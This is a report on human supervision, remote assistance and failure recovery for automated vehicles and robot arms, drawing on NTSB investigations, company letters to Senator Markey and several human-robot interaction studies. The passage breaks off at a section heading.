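On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

- **About 6 seconds before impact**, the operator looked down towards her phone.
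- **At 5.6 seconds**, the system detected the pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each change discarded the record of where she had been. It never predicted her path correctly.
- **At 3.9 seconds**, the vehicle came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view.
- **At 1.2 seconds**, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, partly in case of a false alarm and partly to let the operator take control.
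- **At about 1 second**, the operator looked up. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The gradual decline that Mackworth found does not explain her distraction well, because the show was playing from the start. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

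It named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

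Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators again, and the one in the driver's seat had no duties except watching the road and taking over. If that operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on.

These changes address some causes better than others. A camera can detect someone watching a phone, but it may not detect someone who is facing the road but thinking about something else. A four-hour limit reduces tiredness but does little about a decline that mostly happens in the first 15 minutes. Automatic braking helps whatever the operator is doing, if its sensors detect the hazard.

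A supervisor can pass a check for wakefulness without being vigilant. Train drivers have long had to hold down a pedal or acknowledge a signal at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites studies in which drivers learned to do this automatically, even when their vigilance had fallen. Software that predicts lapses from brain activity or heart rate might do better, but a 2026 review, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, found no predictive model validated on live operational data.

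Companies now differ over whether to keep someone watching. Waymo's remote staff do not monitor its robotaxis continuously, while Tesla still had a safety monitor in at least one of its Austin cars in January 2026.

### Experience and better alerts

Training might help supervisors judge when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics, and five were experienced. Each tunnel had a planned failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more ground the robot covered.

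Novices stepped in earliest, while people with more experience gave the robot time to free itself. Help from the more experienced people let the robot explore significantly more than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference on average and sometimes made matters worse. Even so, in ratings from only 19 people, novices were about as confident as the experienced group, at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8, and more confident than the intermediate group, at 4.2.

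The differences between groups are less certain than they appear from the paper's statistics, because the experienced group was tiny and the analysis treats all 108 missions as independent although each person completed four. The experienced group's patience also suits a robot stuck in a tunnel and harming nobody, but a supervisor who waited ten seconds to see whether a robotaxi would recover could intervene far too late.

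Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. An interface can also point out hazards while the person keeps watching too. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested this with a vest that showed the direction of an approaching hazard by where it vibrated. Eighteen people used camera views, vibrations or both to monitor a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it.

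Vibration raised participants' ratings of their own awareness. With the car, the average score rose from 21.3 with cameras alone to 23.7 with vibration alone and 25.5 with both. With the drone, it rose from 16.0 to 21.5 with vibration, whether or not the cameras were on. Workload ratings hardly changed. Monitoring the drone was more demanding than monitoring the car, with hazards coming from above and below as well as from the sides.

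The study does not show that a vest would help a supervisor notice a rare hazard. A tone announced each encounter, hazards came in every trial, and participants had as long as they liked to respond. The scores are also self-ratings, and people with their screens switched off rated their awareness higher than people who could see the scene. They may have felt well informed because the vest signalled exactly where to expect trouble, using hazard locations that the simulation already contained. On a real road, the vest could not warn of a pedestrian the vehicle's sensors had missed.

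### Aboard, beside or remote

Where the supervisor sits or stands determines what they can perceive and how they can act.

| Supervisor | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor aboard | Sees, hears and feels the vehicle, and can have brakes and steering within reach | Needs at least one person per vehicle, who may have hours with nothing to do and can be hurt in a crash |
| Safety monitor beside the robot | Sees the robot and the people around it directly, and can press a stop button or move an obstacle | Has to keep up with the robot and may stand close enough for it to injure them |
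| Remote monitor of several robots | Can cover robots in different places without travelling | Has a limited view, added delay and divided attention, and cannot touch anything at the scene |

A monitor aboard has the best chance of stopping a fast vehicle, if the company gives them working controls. The Tempe crash shows that a monitor in the seat can still be inattentive. A second person aboard can spot a hazard the monitor has missed, and the NTSB considered that having someone else there also reminds the monitor of their responsibilities.

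A monitor standing beside a slow robot can also intervene by hand. *Attune* notes that interventions are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle or preventing harm to a bystander. A remote supervisor cannot pull a child away from a robot arm or lift a robot off a kerb.

A remote monitor saves labour by dividing their attention among several robots. If someone watches four robots in turn for three seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for nine seconds at a time. In nine seconds, a delivery robot at walking pace covers about 13 metres, and a robotaxi at 30 mph covers 120 metres. How many robots one person can watch depends on much more than these gaps, including how often the robots need help.

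### Errors the robot does not recognise

The best argument for continuous supervision is that it can catch errors that a robot would never ask for help with. In the Tempe crash, the system tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before determining that a collision was imminent. Under exception handling, the car would not have asked for help during that time, but a person watching the road could have seen her.

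Alert people can catch such errors. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people supervise a simulated car on a bend. In each 15-second trial, the steering drifted off course without warning, at rates from barely noticeable to urgent. When participants had no other task, every takeover came while the car was still in its lane. Across the whole experiment, the car left the road in only 0.25% of trials.

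These were ideal conditions for a supervisor, who knew that a failure was coming within seconds and had only to watch the steering. Adding a listening task cut the average safety margin by about a tenth of a second and made people steer less strongly. The study's statistical model still predicted many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures on real roads, because response times varied so much. Most of that variation was between trials by the same person rather than between people, so hiring better supervisors would leave much of the problem in place.

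People are also less likely to catch an error that looks like normal behaviour. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tunnel systems, the robot never got stuck, but near the end it turned back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and on average the robot covered more ground when left alone than when people intervened.

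The defence therefore holds best for slow robots that still make fairly frequent and obvious mistakes, such as a new delivery robot on its first routes, because the supervisor stays in practice and has time to understand what they see. It is much weaker for a fast vehicle that rarely errs. If a robotaxi averaging 30 mph made one dangerous error every 5,000 miles, a supervisor working eight-hour shifts would wait about 21 shifts between errors, and might then have two seconds to respond. Crash records from fleets with safety monitors can show how often the vehicle and supervisor together fail to avoid a crash, but they leave out the collisions that supervisors prevented.

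## When a vehicle asks for help on the road

Remote assistance avoids most of the vigilance problem, because nobody has to watch a vehicle for hours in case it makes a mistake. However, the remote assistant can still answer a request wrongly, and the vehicle may act on that answer.

In letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, seven American companies described how they handle such requests. Six were Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, the robotaxi developers Zoox and Motional, and Nuro, which supplies driving software to carmakers and ride services. Their assistants give advice and do not drive, except that Waymo's can use a 2 mph tool to move a vehicle to the shoulder. Tesla, the seventh, also allows remote driving as a last resort.

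### From the request to the log

Suppose a robotaxi is picking up a passenger outside a stadium, where stewards have put out temporary barriers and traffic in its lane has stopped. Its software cannot interpret the barriers with confidence, so it sends a request for help. Companies set different thresholds for these requests. Zoox's vehicles request help only when they need more input, whereas Waymo's may do so even when they could proceed confidently, as an extra check.

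Vehicles also differ in what they do while they wait. A Motional vehicle first makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and most of its requests come when it is stationary or moving very slowly. A Waymo vehicle keeps control of the driving and continues trying to resolve the request itself. Waymo told the senator that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

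Software then assigns the request to someone. Waymo's system looks for a free assistant certified for that type of request, and a separate team of senior staff deals with collisions, the police and towing. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are. If too many requests come in, it can call in more staff, pass sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis on offer. Tesla's operators can connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns them one.

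The information a remote assistant receives varies by company. Motional's vehicle sends some context, its proposed plan, and views from its outside cameras and sensors, but no picture or sound from the cabin. Zoox's tool shows what the driving system detects, including sounds, and what it plans to do next. Waymo's assistants also check whether a vehicle is occupied or dirty, which requires a view inside.

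At the stadium, a Motional assistant could approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the queue. The vehicle then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment. In a video Waymo published, one of its vehicles delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to make room, then rejoined the road at the assistant's suggestion.

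If the vehicle gets no answer, it uses its fallback. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's assistants cannot solve a problem remotely, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

Every company except Nuro explained some of what it records; Nuro mentions only "detailed logging". Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the tool and links the session to that employee. May Mobility adds the assistant's proposals to the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens, but does not keep the raw data from the vehicle after the session. Motional trains its software on plans that its assistants have reviewed, so that vehicles need less help later. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, which can conflict because an assistant who looks twice at a difficult picture will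 be slower.

### Questions, approvals, paths and commands

The assistant's answer can take several forms, and they leave the vehicle with different amounts to check for itself.

| Guidance | Example | What the vehicle can check | A mistake it might not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | Whether a school bus has its signals on | Very little, if its own sensors left it unsure | A wrong fact |
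| Approval of a proposed plan | Changing lanes to pass a blocked pick-up area | Whether the route is still clear | A clear route that breaks a temporary traffic rule |
| A path or a set of waypoints | A way round construction equipment | Whether the path is clear and the vehicle can follow it | A clear path that leads into a dead end |
| A command to stop or move aside | Pulling over near an emergency scene | Whether it can stop or move without hitting anything | A stopping place that blocks a fire engine |

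Commands are the least common type of help in the companies' accounts. Motional's assistants may tell a vehicle to stop, or to move to a safer place, when it meets an emergency scene or an unusual road condition. A Waymo assistant gave a similar command after one of the company's vehicles struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the assistant called 911 and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. The vehicle had braked by itself, and Waymo says requests for assistance are not meant to help vehicles avoid collisions.

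### Comparing ways to give guidance

Choosing a path suggested by the software seems to be easier than designing one. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote operation guided simulated vehicles through motorway roadworks. They selected one of up to three proposed paths, clicked a series of waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. Between one and four vehicles requested help at once. Each had to cover 600 metres, and participants had two minutes in total to get them all through.

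When participants chose from proposed paths, they left the fewest vehicles waiting, and the vehicles strayed about a quarter less from the middle of the lane than when participants set waypoints or drew paths. Drawing led to the most missed requests, and the gap widened sharply when four vehicles needed help. This is partly because choosing took fewer inputs. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three choices to get one vehicle through, compared with seven sets of waypoints or ten drawn paths. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four.

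In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, a study at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Nick, Käppler and Deml showed 18 people video of six real street scenes, filmed on a rainy day. Participants used a touch pen to answer one request at a time by drawing a path, setting waypoints or, most simply, pressing a button to classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object".

| Way of answering | Workload, Colley and colleagues (20-point scale) | Average time, Nick and colleagues | Workload, Nick and colleagues (21-point scale) |
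|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a proposed path | 6.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Classifying the obstacle | Not tested | 28.1 seconds | 5.0 |
| Setting waypoints | 8.0 | 36.3 seconds | 6.2 |
| Drawing a path | 9.7 | 33.6 seconds | 6.9 |

The differences in time could be due to chance, but classifying the obstacle took significantly less work than the other two methods. Participants also saw the same six scenes with each method and became faster as they went along. Trained assistants answering narrower questions are probably quicker than these beginners. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds".

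Participants in the motorway study liked drawing least and called it imprecise and slow, while those in Karlsruhe liked waypoints least and found them unintuitive. The equipment may explain the difference, since drawing a line is easier with a pen than with a mouse. The Karlsruhe participants also had only one obstacle to get round, whereas the motorway participants had to keep extending the path through a long stretch of roadworks, often with other vehicles waiting.

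Both experiments leave out difficulties that a working assistant would face. The motorway simulation had no latency, and its software always had paths to propose. Colley and colleagues assume that a vehicle can still plan a route but is not confident enough, or not legally permitted, to follow it. A vehicle that has interpreted the scene wrongly may propose only bad routes, and a busy assistant might approve one. Nick and colleagues recorded how long people took to answer, but not whether their answers were right. Their results therefore support using buttons to reduce workload, but do not show whether buttons also reduce mistakes.

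All 18 participants in Karlsruhe rated the front camera view 7 out of 7 for relevance. The side mirrors averaged 5.0, the vehicle's speed 2.6 and the map 1.7. Some of the lower-rated items would be more useful in a real service, because every scene in the study involved an obstacle and the dashboard never changed.

### Why delay matters less than in remote driving

The companies reported quite different delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, combines the letters with the companies' answers to follow-up questions. The figures below are one-way delays.

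| Company | What assistants do | What the vehicle can do with the advice | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Use it or reject it | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | Decide whether and how to follow it | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Act on it only if it finds a safe way to do so | Not disclosed |
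| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others | Reject, adjust or delay it | Usually 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths, tell the vehicle to stop or move aside | Carry it out only if safe at that moment | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Override input that could create a risk | 200 ms |

A remote driver needs a current picture for every steering correction, so a delay affects the whole drive. An assistant usually sends one message, and the vehicle steers and brakes itself before and after the message arrives. Signals take a tenth of a second longer in each direction for Waymo's assistants abroad than for those in the United States. The extra 0.2 seconds per round trip is less than 1% of the 28 seconds that the Karlsruhe participants took to classify an obstacle.

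The senator's office is more worried about delay. It cites the 300 ms limit often given for remote driving, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a dangerous level of delay for remote assistance. It also argues that if a vehicle pulls over when it loses its connection, it must depend on timely advice. The vehicle does depend on advice to finish its trip. Its safety also depends on advice if the connection fails where it cannot reach the roadside without help, because it may then stop in traffic.

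Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo says that network routes affect latency much more than distance does, and that two of its American centres have the same latency although they are over 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that the delay from abroad is two-thirds longer. Both statements are correct, but neither shows that the extra tenth of a second has led to a bad answer.

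A slow answer can still be a problem if the scene changes before it arrives. Suppose an assistant looks at a parked school bus, sees no lights and takes ten seconds to reply. If the bus driver switches the lights on after five seconds, the reply is out of date. A faster network would not help, because almost all of the delay is the assistant's thinking time, so the vehicle has to detect the change itself. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a robotaxi can detect such a conflict only if its software has interpreted the scene correctly.

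### How often vehicles need help

All seven companies declined to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. Waymo wrote that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. It also considers the raw number of requests immaterial, since its vehicles resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility answered that its rate changes constantly and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidential information, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

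The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and said lawmakers and the public need the figures to understand the risks. May Mobility has a point about comparisons, because a company whose vehicles request an extra check even when the software's confidence is high will record more requests than one whose vehicles request help only when stuck, even if both drive equally well.

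But the senator had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That measure would exclude requests that the vehicle resolves without human help. If the companies agreed on a definition, they could publish the number of such changes per 1,000 miles, and outsiders could compare the companies without learning which situations had caused the vehicles difficulty.

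Frequent requests give assistants more chances to make a mistake, though they do not in themselves make a vehicle dangerous. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, a fleet receiving 100 answers a day would get a wrong one about every ten days, while a fleet receiving 10,000 would get about ten a day. Without the number of answers, nobody outside the company can tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

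Two companies gave partial information. Waymo wrote that software improvements had materially reduced requests for help per mile, but gave no numbers. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

Motional's percentages show the mix of requests but not the total number. Suppose its vehicles made 1,000 requests in 2022, of which 900 concerned static obstacles. If the other 100 stayed the same and obstacles fell to 6% of the total, the total would now be about 106. But if there were still 900 obstacle requests and they made up 6% of the total, the total would have risen to 15,000. Motional's explanation makes the first case more plausible, but a reader would need the number of requests and the miles driven to be sure.

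### The wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when the assistant gave a Waymo vehicle a wrong answer about a school bus. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The Waymo vehicle came from the opposite direction and stopped too.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle asked an assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, the sixth vehicle to do so.

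The NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave that answer. The senator's office asked whether high latency had given the assistant outdated information. Ordinary latency is an unlikely cause, because the Waymo vehicle had been standing long enough for three cars to pass before it sent the question. The assistant may have had a frozen or poor picture, or may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading.

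The wording of the question could also have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the assistant had failed to recognise the bus or had missed the lights. Separate questions would have shown Waymo which mistake its assistant had made. If the software had identified a school bus with high confidence and the assistant said it wasn't one, the disagreement could also have prompted a second look.

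By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished a software update to fix a defect that could cause its vehicles to pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping. It recalled 3,067 vehicles over the defect in December. The Austin vehicle passed the bus eight weeks after the update was finished. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review came after the update.

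Austin's school district recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The NTSB has described an assistant's role only in the 12 January event, so the passes should not all be blamed on assistants. Better recognition of school buses could prevent some of them, but it would prevent a pass like the one on 12 January only if the vehicle no longer needed to ask for help, or if it stopped treating a single "No" from an assistant as permission to go.

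### What an onboard check can catch

All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His office replied that the Austin event "casts doubt on this claim". The event disproves the broadest version of the claim, at least for Waymo, but does not disprove a narrower one. Waymo wrote that its system refuses unsafe path suggestions, and that it tests this before every software release. Such a check can catch a danger like the cyclist in Waymo's video, because the vehicle could see the cyclist and predict that their paths would cross.

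In Austin, the path was clear, but driving past the bus was wrong because its signals were on. The vehicle had asked the assistant whether they were on, and it had no reliable information of its own to contradict the answer.

A better check would not easily solve this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 school buses and cannot tell whether their signals are on, and 600 of them do have their signals on. Its assistants are right 99% of the time, so they wrongly answer "No" for 6 of the 600 and correctly answer "No" for 396 of the other 400. A vehicle that receives a "No" can therefore be more than 98% confident that it may go, even though it first estimated that the signals were probably on.

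The vehicle would have good reason to doubt the answer only if its own judgment were about as reliable as the assistant's. If 990 of the 1,000 buses had their signals on, about half of the "No" answers would be wrong. But a vehicle that was already 99% sure would have little reason to ask.

The company can still decide that a 1.5% chance of driving past boarding children is too high. In the example, asking a second assistant after every "No" would cut the wrong permissions from 6 in 1,000 encounters to 6 in 100,000, provided the two assistants made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes might not be independent if both saw the same blurred picture or watched the same cars drive past.

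Checks on the assistants cannot remove such mistakes either. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, spending several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. But even a well-trained assistant will sometimes misread a picture, and assistants have little reason to look twice when the questions are fast and simple.

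A vehicle could instead accept a "Yes" at once and stay stopped, but act on a "No" only after a second assistant agreed or its own cameras had found no flashing lights for several seconds. Under this rule, Waymo's vehicle would probably have stayed where it was. Vehicles would wait somewhat longer behind buses that had merely parked, and assistants would have more work.

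## Robot arms and humanoids: clearing failures and learning from them

A robot arm bolted to a warehouse floor can usually stop and wait without endangering anyone, unlike a robotaxi that stops for a school bus with traffic behind it. A failure therefore mainly reduces output, as parcels pile up in front of the arm and the machines it feeds run short. Waiting can still cause harm, since an arm may be holding an open container and a humanoid has to keep its balance.

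An arm may also repeat one task thousands of times a day, so the same failures keep recurring. Companies can record how operators deal with these failures and train the robot on the recordings, so an operator who gets an arm moving again may also be teaching it.

### Choosing the next parcel

Plus One Robotics makes vision software for arms that pick parcels, and its customers include UPS, FedEx and DHL. It also sells a remote help service called Yonder, which its chief executive, Erik Nieves, explained to Robotics 24/7 for an issue published in April 2024. The figures he gave are the company's own.

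A separate camera photographs the pile while the arm carries the previous parcel away, so the software has usually chosen the next parcel before the arm returns. If its confidence in the choice falls below a threshold, it alerts a remote operator, whom the company calls a crew chief. The crew chief looks at the robot's view and chooses a parcel, and the arm then makes the movement itself. Nieves said a robot that stops is seldom broken and is usually "just confused".

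An intervention takes about six seconds, and Nieves does not expect that to get much shorter. The arms have to complete at least 25 cycles a minute, so an arm misses two or three picks in that time. He did not say how often the arms need help.

These requests come before the arm moves, so a good answer prevents a failed pick. If a parcel slips from the gripper anyway, the robot can repeat the same steps. The camera takes a new picture, and the software chooses again, calling the crew chief if it is still unsure.

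Some errors appear only after the arm has put something down. A second camera checks each parcel's position and orientation, and whether the arm has picked up two parcels at once. If it has, the arm can pick one back up, hold it until the other has moved on, and then set it down. For DHL, Plus One instead has the conveyor run backwards and drop both parcels into a reject bin. An employee sorts them by hand while the arm keeps working.

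### What a failure costs in output

An arm's output depends on its cycle time *c*, the number of seconds a normal pick takes. It also depends on the failure rate *p*, the share of picks that stop the arm, and on the recovery time *r*. Recovery time is how long the arm stands idle after a failure, including the wait for an operator and any extra time for the retry. If the arm eventually completes every failed pick, the average pick takes *c* + *p* × *r* seconds, which gives:

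**Output per hour = 3,600 ÷ (*c* + *p* × *r*)**

At 25 picks a minute, *c* is 2.4 seconds. If 2% of picks fail and a remote operator gets the arm going again in 10 seconds, failures add 0.2 seconds to the average pick. If recovery instead takes 5 minutes because someone has to come to the arm, failures add 6 seconds, more than twice as long as the pick itself.

| | Picks per hour at 25 a minute | Picks per hour at 7 a minute |
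|---|---|---|
| No failures | 1,500 | 420 |
| 2% fail, 10 seconds to recover remotely | 1,385 (8% fewer) | 410 (2% fewer) |
| 2% fail, 5 minutes to recover on site | 429 (71% fewer) | 247 (41% fewer) |

The second column uses the rate Nieves mentioned for robots that pick single items for orders. The faster arm loses a larger share of its output because it would have made more picks in each idle second. A company using only on-site recovery would have to cut the failure rate from 2% of picks to one in 1,500 to match the remote service.

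Most of the five minutes may pass before anyone notices the stopped arm and walks over. An employee already nearby might clear the failure in 30 seconds, in which case the faster arm would complete 1,200 picks an hour.

Some failures, such as a burst box, still need someone on site. Suppose one failure in ten needs a visit and the rest take 10 seconds to clear remotely. The average recovery time is then 39 seconds, 30 of them due to visits, and the faster arm's output falls to 1,132 picks an hour. Halving the number of visits would add 114 picks an hour, while answering remote requests in 6 seconds instead of 10 would add only 26.

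The formula also helps explain why a reject bin is useful. If the arm never stops and sends 2% of its picks to the bin, it delivers 1,470 good parcels an hour, more than with remote recovery, but someone has to deal with the 30 rejected picks by hand.

### A packaging task in a Siemens factory

Siemens tried a harder job at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags, fit it into the space left in a cardboard box, and press it down so the box would close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot learned the task and why it failed.

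The team started from Pi0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Operators steered the arms through the task with virtual-reality equipment, and the team trained the model on the recordings. They recorded about 900 attempts in a laboratory, then 2,535 more at the factory, amounting to about 10 hours. They began with thin piles of neatly arranged bags and made the task harder only when the robot succeeded at least 70% of the time.

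The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In each of two trials under realistic conditions, the robot tried to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags, with a minute for each bag. The published breakdown of errors is consistent with 13 failures per trial, which would mean a success rate of 57%. It is also consistent with 26 failures, but a success rate that low is hard to reconcile with the 70% the robot had reached on easier piles.

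In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, where they would stop the box from closing. In 23%, the robot picked up more than one bag. In 15%, it did not push the bag fully into the box, and in 15% it gripped the bag badly or missed it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some attempts went wrong in more than one way.

Remote help might not have solved all of these problems. The team attributes a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view of the objects, and a remote operator using the same cameras would have had the same view. One robot would also have needed help often, about 26 times an hour if 13 bags in 30 failed and each attempt took a minute.

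The team also had doubts about how it had taught the robot to recover. Operators had steered the arms into a failure and then out of it, but staged failures may differ from the ones the robot gets into by itself. The team recommends instead letting the robot fail and then handing control to an operator.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A handover needs a rule for when the robot should call someone. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combined two warning signs. Under their rule, the robot asks for help when

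**novelty > δ or risk > β**

where δ and β are thresholds.

Novelty measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The researchers train several copies of the robot's control program on different samples of human demonstrations, then compare the movements the copies output. These movements differ more in unfamiliar situations, so their variance serves as the novelty score.

Risk is one minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task from its current position, with later success counting for less. It identifies situations that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as lining up a peg with a hole.

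The researchers set the thresholds according to how often an operator can accept requests. If that is 1% of time steps, they set each threshold at the value that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. Either sign is enough to trigger a request, so the robot would request help in between 1% and 2% of those situations, and probably more often if its surroundings changed.

The rule for handing control back is stricter. The operator keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to the operator's own and the risk is below its median for past situations. With a single threshold, control could pass back and forth several times over one difficulty. This matters because every switch takes time, which the researchers include in their measure of the operator's burden:

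**Burden = number of requests × (switching time + time spent helping)**

For example, ten requests that each need 5 seconds of switching and 6 seconds of help take 110 seconds. Five requests that each need twice as much help take 85 seconds.

Ten people tested ThriftyDAgger by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, it improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%. As with road vehicles, the rule cannot help when the robot does not detect a problem.

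*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes software that detects failures by measuring how far the robot's current attempt has strayed from the closest recorded demonstration. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold based on successful attempts, and a request for help joins a queue for the next free operator. If the robot has displaced objects, for instance by tipping over a cup of marbles, it returns to an earlier position while a person puts them back.

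On four real tasks, including hanging up a mug and folding a towel, the detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, with failed and successful attempts weighted equally. That accuracy would be less useful on a parcel line where failures are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. In 1,000 picks with 20 failures, it would catch 19 and raise 49 false alarms, so 72% of its alarms would be false. If every alarm stopped the arm for 10 seconds, an arm working at 25 picks a minute would complete about 1,170 picks an hour, compared with 1,385 if only real failures stopped it.

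### How corrections become training data

Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCopilot*, describe the basic training loop:

1. People demonstrate the task a few times, and the researchers train a first control program on the recordings.
2. The robot attempts the task by itself while an operator watches.
3. When the robot goes wrong, the operator takes over, corrects the mistake and hands control back.
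4. The system stores the operator's movements together with what the robot's sensors recorded.
5. The researchers retrain the program with the new data, and the robot tries again.

Corrections cover situations that ordinary demonstrations leave out. A skilled demonstrator rarely grips a part crookedly, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The robot's small errors lead it into such situations, and a program trained only on good demonstrations may then make the error worse.

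Wu and colleagues tested this on two industrial tasks. In a picking task, a robot trained on 12 demonstrations had a completion rate of 39%. Adding 24 more demonstrations raised the rate to 67%, while adding 24 corrected attempts raised it to 78%. In a parts-transport task, ten extra demonstrations brought the rate to 58% and ten corrected attempts brought it to 92%. The operators also had less to do during the corrected attempts, because the robot did part of the work.

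Their equipment makes it easier to take over. The operator holds a pair of small arms that follow the robot's movements while it works by itself, so they already match the robot's position when the operator takes control. They also let the operator feel some of the force on the robot.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, Sirius, that varies how much each part of a recording counts in training. An operator watches one arm continuously, and the software divides the recordings into the original demonstrations, the robot's own work, the operator's interventions, and roughly the last two seconds before each intervention. It ignores those two seconds because the robot was probably already making a mistake while the operator was reacting.

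Sirius also gives interventions half of the total training weight. Each moment's weight is its group's desired share of the data divided by the group's actual share, so if interventions make up 10% of the recordings, each moment of intervention gets a weight of five. Tests that limited how much data was stored support this emphasis. In one simulated task, keeping only the 500 attempts with the most interventions, about 15% of the data, worked at least as well as keeping everything.

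The operator was in control for a smaller share of the recorded moments over three rounds of work and retraining, which suggests that corrections reduce the later need for help. The robot's success rate without help also rose, so growing trust in the robot is unlikely to fully explain why operators stepped in less. Only one operator took part in each task, and that person still had to watch constantly.

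Yu and colleagues let the robots request help, so people no longer had to watch them constantly. They report that the intervention rate over several rounds was less than half that of earlier methods that need full-time supervision.

### Two operators and twelve robots

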